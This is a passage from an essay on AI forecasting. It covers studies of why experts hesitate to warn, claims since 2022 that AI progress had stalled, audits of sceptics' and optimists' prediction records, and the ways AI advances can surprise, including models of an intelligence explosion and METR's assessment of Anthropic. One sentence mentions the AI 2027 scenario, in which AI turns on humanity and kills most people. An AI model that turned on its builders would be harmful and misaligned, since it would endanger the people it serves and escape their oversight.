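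Another study separated fear of blame from the size of the risk. Some participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others a storm with a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same for both storms, but someone who warns about the unlikely storm will almost certainly look wrong. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously about the unlikely storm than about the likely one.

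The team also surveyed 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Respondents worried more about being criticised for warning of an unlikely but major AI risk than of a likely but smaller one, even though the question described both as equally important to prepare for. Their fear is realistic, since judges and lawyers in another of the studies considered a warning less justified if the danger had not occurred, although the person giving the warning could not have known the outcome.

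The scenarios were all imaginary, and a real expert with millions of lives at stake might behave differently. The effects were also moderate, and even people who had to give their names were on average more willing than not to warn about the virus. Fear of blame can stop people from warning about a danger nobody has predicted before, so the studies do not show that AI's past failures make experts quieter. However, they show that silence is poor evidence of disbelief, so when AI researchers stopped talking about human-level AI after the early 1970s, some may still have thought it possible but not wanted to make the next famous wrong prediction.

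People were much more willing to warn when someone else had already done so. A first warning from a respected expert could therefore lead colleagues to voice warnings they had kept to themselves, and public concern could rise quickly without new evidence about the risk.

### From weather warnings to AI promises

The early AI predictions that failed were mostly promises, and people have less to lose by believing a promise than by obeying a warning. A family that shelters from a tornado that never comes loses sleep and perhaps a day's work, while a newspaper reader who believed Simon's forecasts in 1960 lost almost nothing when they failed. Sponsors did lose money, which is a reason to expect a stronger reaction from them than from the public. The history of AI funding fits this, and so does Roger Schank's 1984 complaint that ordinary people assumed computers could already do what he was working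 on.

The best-known promises are also old. People who were adults when the expert-systems market collapsed are now in their fifties or older, so most of the public can only know about it second-hand. People in the weather experiments saw one failure after another within minutes, and even then the effect was modest.

The early promises may have done more harm in one respect than a typical false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcano warnings, argues that people stop responding soonest when they treat each alert as a yes-or-no prediction and the predictions keep failing. Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer chess champion was that kind of prediction, whereas McCarthy's "four to four hundred years" would have been much harder to prove wrong.

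The automation scare of the early 1960s is probably the closest AI has come to a classic false alarm. The scare faded as unemployment fell, so it is hard to tell how much the failed promises contributed to its decline.

People who stop trusting those who promise great things from AI may still trust those who warn about it. The British experiment is some evidence that distrust stays fairly narrow. After many false alarms, people paid a little less attention to warnings but reacted no differently to forecasts of a normal season. If the same is true of claims about AI, a person tired of company announcements might still listen to a safety researcher. This is less likely when the same people make both the promises and the warnings, as the heads of AI companies often do.

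After many missed alarms, people in the experiment paid more for protection whether or not they received a warning. Someone who heard from experts that computers were nowhere near writing useful programs, and then watched them do it, has experienced something like a missed alarm. Recent surprises of this kind could therefore undo some of the complacency that earlier failures produced.

Some evidence comes from studies of trust in AI systems. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, reports an experiment by Tobias Peters and a colleague at the centre, in which people received advice from an AI system. They trusted it less as the advice got worse, and their confidence did not fully return when it improved. Freel and colleagues (2025) mention studies in which any noticeable error reduced trust by about the same amount, however serious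 it was. If people judged the whole field this way, they might be slow to notice when AI improved. But losing trust in a tool that has just given bad advice is different from doubting a forecast about what future tools will do.

None of these studies tested whether hearing about failed AI predictions makes people take a new AI warning less seriously. Researchers could test this directly by showing half of a large sample a list of failed AI forecasts, giving everyone the same warning about a future system, and comparing how many people in each half supported precautions. It would also help to show a third group a list of things that experts wrongly said AI could not do, since most people in 2026 have heard about both kinds of mistake.

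## Claims since 2022 that AI progress had stalled

Anyone who has followed the news since 2022 has read several times that AI progress had stalled, most prominently in 2022, late 2024 and August 2025. If disappointment is leading people to dismiss AI today, these episodes are a likelier cause than twentieth-century failures such as Simon's forecasts and the collapse of expert systems, which most people know only second-hand, if at all.

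### How people decide that AI has stalled

Most people judge AI by the models that companies release. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, with many smaller releases in between. Someone who used only those two models would have noticed a much bigger change than someone who used every release. Ten successive improvements of 20% make a product about six times better, but a customer who buys every version never sees a jump of more than 20%.

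Researchers and investors often look at the returns from one method instead. Since 2020 that method has usually been scaling, or training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that year that language models got better at predicting text as they grew, following a pattern called a power law. In a power law, errors fall by the same fraction each time developers multiply the computing power by the same amount. If a tenfold increase cuts errors by 10%, a hundredfold increase cuts them by 19%, and a thousandfold increase by 27%. *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Cal Newport's New Yorker essay of August 2025, misleadingly compares a power law to a hockey stick. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before, even when the law holds perfectly, so a falling return on each extra dollar is what the scaling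 law predicts and doesn't show that scaling has stopped working. Scaling would have stopped working if errors no longer followed the curve, or if lower errors no longer made models more useful.

Other people judge AI progress by AI companies' finances. But a company can spend far more than it earns on a technology that is improving quickly, especially if its competitors' products improve just as quickly and force prices down, so heavy losses wouldn't show that the technology doesn't work.

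### Marcus's wall, 2022

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, made the best-known claim that AI progress had stalled in his 2022 Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.

Marcus cited several failures. He and a colleague had given GPT-3, then the best-known language model, a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had found that models even larger than GPT-3 were not reliably better at truthfulness, reasoning or common sense. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, a symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by a score of three to one. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton had said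 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but Marcus wrote six years later that it had not replaced any.

His wording was more cautious than his title. He wrote that AI "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He was right that predicting the next word is not the same as understanding a text, and that the scaling laws were only observations, which might not hold forever. Kaplan's team had admitted that they had no solid theory of why the laws held.

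The suggestion that scaling was near its limit was wrong. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and GPT-4, released the following March, was such a clear improvement that, as Newport puts it, nobody needed a bar chart to see it. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. The essay did argue that, and the question is still open because developers of today's best models rely on other training methods as well as size. But a reader who took the title literally would have expected little progress in 2023 and been badly surprised.

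Marcus recalled that no other essay of his had drawn ridicule from so many people, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He told Newport that it had in effect "excommunicated" him from machine learning. The studies by Caviola and colleagues suggest that experts who fear blame may keep quiet about dangers. If experts also fear ridicule for expressing doubts, a field can sound more confident in public than its members are.

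### Larger models disappoint, late 2024

The next claims of a stall came partly from inside the industry. In spring 2024, Altman told employees that OpenAI's next major model, code-named Orion, would be significantly better than GPT-4. By November, according to a report in The Information that Newport quotes, Orion was better than earlier models, but the improvement was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had long believed in scaling, told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing.

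In *Looking Back at 2024*, the journalist John Battelle (2024) listed headlines in which the press reported that the AI revolution was losing steam, that the next great leap was behind schedule, and that AI's training data was disappearing. He had predicted a pause in AI a year earlier, and he counted these stories as evidence that he had been right.

The observation about scaling seems to have been correct. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 advanced chips, using many times the computing power OpenAI had reportedly used for GPT-4, and the model did not clearly beat its rivals. But developers had already begun to improve their models in other ways. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Another was letting the model do more computation before answering. OpenAI used both in o1, a model designed for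 step-by-step reasoning, which it released in December 2024 as the gloomy headlines were appearing.

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a widely read newsletter attacking the AI industry. In a 2024 passage collected by the Hacker News commenter simianwords, he wrote that he saw "no signs" that the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, could do significantly more than it already did. He thought that models' tendency to make things up would not improve and that this limited their performance.

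The engineer Dan Luu says in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) that this looked wrong even then. In 2024, Luu had noticed that AI wrote fairly good code when it was run in a loop until the code compiled and passed its tests. The model still made mistakes, but ordinary software caught many of them. A similar method eases the shortage of training text. If a computer can check whether an answer is right, a model can attempt problems and its correct attempts can be used as new training examples.

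These methods partly support Marcus's view. In his 2022 essay, he recommended combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by fixed rules, and a compiler is one such program. But in these systems the neural network writes the code, and he seems to have expected it to do far less of the work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected fast AI progress, also predicted a pause in scaling. His 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, written when he was a researcher at a small non-profit, described companies in 2024 refining their existing models instead of training new or bigger ones. He did not think this stall in model size would stop AI from improving.

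### The reaction to GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 after customers had waited nearly two and a half years, and users complained within hours. A popular reviewer found it better than an earlier model at writing a chess game with Pokémon for pieces, but worse than another at designing a birthday invitation. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Later that month, a radio host introducing an interview with Newport carried by NSPR (2025) mentioned disappointed customers, a dip in technology stocks, an MIT report that cast doubt on AI's value at work, and Altman's own talk of a bubble.

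Newport's essay is the most careful version of the case. He accepted that GPT-5 wrote better code and that newer models wrote more natural prose, but he thought these gains were narrow and incremental. He compared training a large model to building a car and the newer methods to tuning it, and wrote that no amount of tweaking would turn a Camry into a Ferrari. He also cited two studies of models that reason step by step. Apple researchers had found that these models failed completely on puzzles beyond a modest level of complexity, and a team at Arizona State University called their reasoning "a brittle mirage" that vanished on problems unlike those in their training.

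He was right that GPT-5 was mostly a refinement of models that OpenAI had already released. Customers were comparing it with models only a few months old, so it was a poor test of progress since GPT-4. The car comparison also relied on the assumption that tuning could add only a little, which has not held up. By late 2026 the best models were finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in October OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics, which a model can't have memorised because nobody had found them before. A model may still fail on easier problems of an unfamiliar kind, so the findings of the two studies may have been right for the models tested, but they were a bad guide to what later models would do.

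Newport's prediction was conditional. If the sceptics were right, he wrote, the tools would improve gradually, most people would use them for limited tasks, and a few fields, such as programming, would change dramatically. He was right about programming. On his website, Newport partly blamed executives for the swings between euphoria and dread. Altman, for example, had said that AI could rival a job seeker with a PhD. GPT-5 would have disappointed fewer people if OpenAI had promised less, which fits the first two claims of the four-claim argument well.

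But neither Newport nor Marcus said that people could ignore AI. Newport called the apparent slowdown a "reprieve" and wanted people to use it to write effective regulations and develop digital ethics. Marcus thought new techniques might still produce artificial general intelligence as early as the 2030s. Someone who followed their advice would have been better prepared for 2026 than an enthusiast who expected rapid progress and made no plans.

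### Losses as evidence of a stall

Zitron has also made claims about money. Newport reports his calculation that seven large American technology companies had invested $560 billion in AI over 18 months and earned about $35 billion from it. These companies also made up about 35% of the value of the US stock market, so a collapse in their value would hurt many people's pensions. The gap is worrying, but it somewhat overstates the problem because companies expect to earn money from data centres for several years after paying for them.

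*OpenAI Appears to Be Missing Its Sales Goals by a Vast Margin* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI was on course to miss a five-year revenue projection, apparently for advertising, by more than 90%. *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a defender of Zitron who expects programmers to move much of their work to cheaper models that anyone can download and run. AI companies might then never earn enough to meet their commitments, and a surplus of data centres could damage the lenders and insurers who paid for them.

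These are good reasons to worry about the companies and their investors, but poor evidence that AI has stopped improving. The last one suggests nearly the opposite, because if customers leave expensive models for cheap ones that are good enough, capable AI will spread faster while its developers earn less. Luu adds that existing models would still change a good deal even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless. A government that took a stock-market crash to mean the end of AI could therefore be caught unprepared.

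### Zitron's record

Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, divides experts into sceptics who sound reasonable but keep being wrong and alarmists who sound insane but keep being right. His main evidence about the sceptics is Luu's audit. By Bregman's count, Luu went through 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. Some of the clearest failures are about business:

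| Zitron's view | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta, Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow (November 2024) | In 2025 revenue rose 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft |
| Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot is absurd (2025) | Gemini reached 750 million |
| Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, could not plausibly sell for $10 billion | It sold for $60 billion in 2026 |
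| The AI bubble will burst "no later than Q2 2026" | The second quarter ended without a crash |

Zitron also misdescribed the present. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI's products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu reports that, with a few minutes of direction from a programmer, an AI can now build a new text-search engine and tune it for a particular use, which he thinks would once have cost more than a million dollars. In June 2026, Zitron (2026) still claimed in *AI Is Slowing Down* that progress was slowing, though Luu says Zitron had by then admitted some limited improvement.

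Luu found the predictions by asking ChatGPT for a list that wasn't biased towards right or wrong ones, then reading the posts it linked to. He excluded predictions that were untestable or bound to come true. One critic had accused Zitron of wrongly predicting that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Luu found that Zitron had actually said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, so the prediction was right, but Luu left it out of the score because an unprofitable company has few other options.

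That was a reasonable decision, but it lowered Zitron's score. Luu is also openly contemptuous of Zitron, and he expects his own post to contain several errors. He has already corrected one, after a reader pointed out that a prediction he had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5.

The 25 misses are also related, because someone who believes that AI has peaked will predict that chatbots will miss their targets, start-ups will fail and the bubble will burst. If that belief is false, most of those predictions will fail together. The audit is strong evidence that Zitron's central belief was wrong and that he held it with far too much confidence, but it is much weaker evidence about sceptics who reason differently. In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, Nick Heer agrees with Luu about Zitron but complains that more sober and accurate critics get less attention.

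Zitron responded to his missed predictions by no longer giving dates. After the bubble forecast, he wrote that attaching predictions to a time was not very useful, and Luu found that Zitron's later claims were mostly untestable or not yet due. Yudkowsky's warnings also lack dates and are open to the same objection.

### The optimists' records

People who expected too much of AI have also made poor predictions. In 2022 Luu checked the predictions of well-known futurists, using a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing them himself. Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted ever-faster technological progress, claimed that 86% of his predictions had come true. Luu checked a widely cited list of them and found that 7% had. His figures were 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the futurist Patrick Dixon.

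Kurzweil's failed prediction about life expectancy shows how he made forecasts. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so people would gain remaining years faster than they used them up. But life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, mostly because poorer countries were catching up. Kurzweil had overstated the trend and assumed that it would accelerate, without asking what was causing it.

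Bregman praises today's successful forecasters for assuming that a rising line would keep rising, but Kurzweil did that too. Luu found that the better predictors he examined knew their subjects in detail and learned from their mistakes, so a forecaster's reasons for expecting a trend to continue probably matter more than the fact that it has continued so far.

More recent forecasts of rapid progress have a mixed record. Jessica Taylor graded a dozen predictions about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions*, and most had overestimated progress. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on a hard general-knowledge test, but the best model scored 37.2%. Only Taylor's own prediction clearly underestimated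 progress. Marcus correctly predicted that no single AI system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

Some of these forecasts were right about the direction but too early. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, though this took longer than Amodei predicted. Taylor's list also includes a 2025 forecast by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser that models would be able to work on their own for eight-hour days by mid-2026, which has roughly come true for software. But another forecaster on her list saw "zero chance" that AI would fail to do all jobs by the end of 2026, and with less than a month left, AI clearly can't do all jobs.

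The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record of predictions. It makes about ten a year and grades them the following year. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. It has done much better at predicting what AI companies would build and sell than at predicting investment, where only one of four graded predictions was fully right. The report says its misses were mostly about timing, such as predicting a billion-dollar training run too soon, but it doesn't treat this as an excuse, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". The same rule should apply to Zitron's predictions when his fans say that he is merely early.

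### Kokotajlo's record

Bregman's best example of a successful alarmist is Kokotajlo, whose 2021 scenario described AI agents browsing the web and hundreds of millions of people regularly using chatbots by 2026. Both have happened. A reader graded the scenario's first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

| Year described | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
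| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

This is an impressive result for a scenario written more than a year before ChatGPT, especially since Kokotajlo offered it as one way things might go, not as a list of forecasts. He was fairly close on how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use. But the share of his predictions graded fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. One of his clearest mistakes was predicting that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 because chatbots had already found most of their users. The grader spent about an hour on the whole exercise, relied mostly on intuition, and thought Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated AI's capabilities.

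So Bregman exaggerates when he writes that the alarmists have been proven right for ten years. He also says that the world is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI kills most of humanity in 2030. That estimate comes from Kokotajlo's own organisation and concerns how fast AI is improving. The frightening events in the scenario are still in the future. A forecaster who is right about AI's abilities has earned some trust on that subject, but that doesn't show whether an AI would turn on the people who built it.

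### How the choice of predictions affects the score

If 1,000 commentators each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them will get all ten right. A writer who looks for accurate forecasters afterwards will find that person and may mistake luck for insight. Kokotajlo's scenario is much too detailed for luck to explain everything it got right, but Bregman still chose him after seeing the results. It is just as easy to present Zitron as the typical sceptic, because his mistakes are so quotable.

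People who expect something dramatic are more likely to publish their predictions, as was the case with the older forecasts that AI Impacts studied. Taylor points out that this may explain why most of the predictions she collected were too optimistic.

Easy predictions raise a score without showing much insight. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100% in Luu's audit, mostly by betting against other people's rash forecasts. Luu also chose him from memory, as a contrast to the futurists, so Caplan's score and Kurzweil's don't measure the same thing. The State of AI Report says that it could improve its score by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, but that such predictions would tell readers nothing.

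An audit done in 2026 mostly tests predictions that something would happen quickly, whether a breakthrough or a crash. Forecasts that AI would transform the economy by 2030 are not yet due, and no one can ever confirm the claim that human-level AI will never arrive.

For these reasons, Zitron's 4% and Kokotajlo's 54% can't be compared directly. A fair comparison would give sceptics and optimists the same questions in advance and ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The records we have are still enough to conclude that people who said between 2022 and 2025 that AI had reached its limits were wrong, as were people who named an early date for AI to do everything.

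### Weaknesses that remain in late 2026

Sceptics can still point to a wide gap between optimists' forecasts and what AI does. The entrepreneur Emad Mostaque predicted in 2025 that by 2026 an AI would probably do any job on a computer screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. AI research is mostly done on a computer, and AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it. Yet according to Bregman, Anthropic's AI led only 26% of the company's AI research tasks in August 2026.

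That figure measures how much AI could do in August, but whether progress has stalled depends on how fast AI is improving. In March the share had been 1%. Bregman also cites a November finding by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Luu asked ChatGPT and Claude to check the facts in his post about Zitron. Both found real errors, which he corrected before publishing, though ChatGPT also objected to some of his jokes. A year earlier, he had found such checks nearly useless.

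## How an advance in AI can come as a surprise

AI's progress in 2026 surprised both people who thought it had stalled and some people whose job was to measure it. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), METR's team had not expected much acceleration at Anthropic before finding it.

Even well-informed people can be surprised by an advance in AI. A system that improves steadily can become useful or affordable quite suddenly. Progress can also speed up because of a new method or because AI helps with the research, and companies can keep their best models secret.

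### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a record has been rising by one point a year and an invention raises it by 50 points at once, the jump counts as about 50 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years a discontinuity.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 37 or 38 technological trends (it gives both numbers). It identifies ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. The most extreme was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Another five events were clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. The paper also counts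 48 less certain jumps, mostly in trends too noisy or too short to show what normal progress would have been.

About 32% of the trends contained at least one of the century-long jumps. The figure for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose many of its trends after people suggested that they contained jumps. On average, each trend had one such jump per thousand years of data, so someone who watched a single trend for 30 years would have had about a 3% chance of seeing one. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the data.

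The size of a jump depends on which curve the researcher fits to the earlier points. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Compared with a trend of steady growth in ship size, it came about 400 years early. But British warships had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that allows for this, the ship was only about 11 to 13 years early.

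AI Impacts found no large jump in either of the two AI trends it studied. Chess programs improved so smoothly that one result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But it changed many researchers' minds about neural networks, so a modest jump in scores can cause a large change of opinion.

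Measuring an advance in years of earlier progress works less well when a technology is already moving fast. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in 2026, using METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It estimates that the horizon rose from about 12 hours for an earlier Anthropic model to 87 hours, though real work is often vaguer and more complex than METR's test tasks. This sevenfold gain put the model only about six months ahead of the trend. If an ability doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. Hardly any AI advance could pass AI Impacts' ten-year test, so an institution that needs two years to write a rule should worry about much smaller jumps.

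### Steady progress that crosses a threshold

Many jobs are worth giving to a machine only if it can finish them. If any mistake ruins a job and mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing it is the reliability of each step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
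| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A company that tried an AI on a 20-step job would have found it nearly useless if it was 90% reliable at each step. At 99%, the AI would complete the job most of the time, although anyone who tested single steps would have seen a rise of only nine percentage points. The company might reasonably have stopped paying attention after the first trial. Real AI agents can often notice and repair their own mistakes, so they become useful at lower reliability than these figures suggest, but that makes it harder to predict when they will become useful.

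Two of the jumps on Grace's list happened this way. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at up to 30 miles an hour in 1903, about the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner a few years later. Aeroplanes then got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. This was more than a century of progress in a day for people who followed shipping records, but those who followed aeroplanes knew that both speed and range had been rising.

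The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was certain to break the speed record by a wide margin. It cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks anyone watching rocket speeds could have forecast this.

For AI, this means that people who track only final effects, such as jobs lost or networks breached, will usually be more surprised than people who track reliability. The second group still has to guess the threshold. The distance of an ocean crossing could be looked up, but nobody knows exactly how reliable an AI must be before a law firm or a criminal gang would prefer it to a person.

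### Falling cost

An AI ability can also spread suddenly, long after it first appears, because the price of using it has fallen. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year, $59 in two years and less than $5 in three. If a bank doesn't protect itself against an attack because ordinary criminals can't afford to carry it out, they could be able to afford it within two or three years, even if the best AI gains no new abilities in that time.

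Lower prices can also make an unreliable system useful. If one attempt at a 20-step job succeeds 12% of the time, and the price falls 13-fold, a user can make 13 attempts for the old price of one. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 81%, almost the same as for a single attempt in which each step is 99% reliable. This works only if the attempts fail independently and the user can easily tell which one succeeded. Checking a program that must pass a test is easier than checking legal advice.

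Falling prices should be the easiest AI surprise to foresee, since prices are public and have fallen fairly regularly. But news about AI is mostly about new records, which don't change when last year's best performance becomes cheap. Prices for particular abilities can also fall much faster than the average. Epoch AI found that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

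### New methods and unused computing power

An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computing power, that a new method can use immediately. If a data centre can run 10,000 copies of an AI program and engineers find a method that needs a tenth of the computing power, it can run 100,000 copies as soon as they install the method. Nobody has to build more hardware, so outsiders may see no preparation.

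The atomic bomb drew on an overhang of this kind, since the energy in uranium had always been there. Grace points out that by the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, and the United States then spent the equivalent of about $23 billion in 2018 money. High-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, are another example. A Nobel-winning theory of 1957 seemed to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero, so physicists who knew the theory had more reason to be surprised by later discoveries than people who had never heard of it. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that limit, and the next year a related material did so at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

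Disappointment can create an overhang, because computers keep getting better after researchers abandon a method, and anyone who returns to it years later has much more computing power. The Atlantic telegraph had a similar history. The first cable worked for about a month in 1858, taking 16 hours to send a 98-word message, and then failed. According to Grace, the second took another eight years mostly because it lacked support, although the businessman Cyrus Field kept raising money. The second cable was again more than a century ahead of the earlier trend.

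According to the four-claim argument, disappointment makes people less ready for an advance. The telegraph suggests that disappointment can also make the advance more abrupt, by delaying work that was already possible. In AI, the obvious candidate for this effect is neural networks, which were long neglected. Their neglect seems to have produced a smaller jump than one might expect, since AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in its contest.

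A large stock of neglected ideas is less likely now, because thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better methods and can immediately use whatever they find. However, AI companies also own far more computers than they did in 2012, so a much more efficient method would have larger effects if someone found one.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The surprise that worries AI researchers most is an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration that occurs when AI improves the research that produces better AI. I. J. Good expected one in 1959 but could not estimate how fast it would be. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that much depends on a number they call *r*. Software efficiency is how much AI work the same computers can do, and *r* is the number of times it doubles each time the total amount of research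 ever done on it doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. Two things then happen with every doubling of efficiency:

- The same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast.
- Good ideas become harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the last one.

Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2, or 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>, times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the later ones go like this:

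| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for all of the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |

If *r* is below 1, new ideas become harder to find more quickly than AI can speed up the search, and progress slows unless people add more computers. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

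The formula can't hold forever, because at *r* = 2 it gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. At some point software must approach a physical or mathematical limit, and *r* must fall. Researchers also need computers to run experiments, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of machines may spend much of their time waiting. If experiments are the main constraint, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress much less than the formula implies.

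Davidson and Houlden add some of these complications in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their model includes the initial speed-up when AI takes over all the research, the diminishing returns from having many researchers work at once, and how far software is from its limits. Their central estimate of *r* is about 1.2, but they consider anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible, which covers both an explosion and a slowdown. They guess that once AI can do all the research, which it can't yet, there is roughly a 60% chance that it will make more than three years of progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that it will make more than ten years of progress in that time.

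A forecaster who watched only the speed of progress could miss an approaching explosion, because automation speeds up a project very little until it covers nearly all the work. If coding is 30% of the work of building a model and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would be only slightly better, since people would still have to do the other 70%. The pace of progress could change little for years while AI took over one task after another, then rise sharply when it took over the last few.

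### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In autumn 2026 the evidence from two leading AI companies seemed to conflict. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers. They used an index that combines many tests into one score to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress was 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

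Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its progress since then look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, and progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing for training did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. He also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for work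 that is harder to score.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are a reason to give the exact figure less weight, but METR took no payment from Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

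A month earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, had found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that humans remained involved and there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration." Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is what one would expect if AI had sped up coding but few of the other steps in AI research.

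In an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) cites the Financial Times as the source of the remarks and says they also concerned the lab's faster releases.

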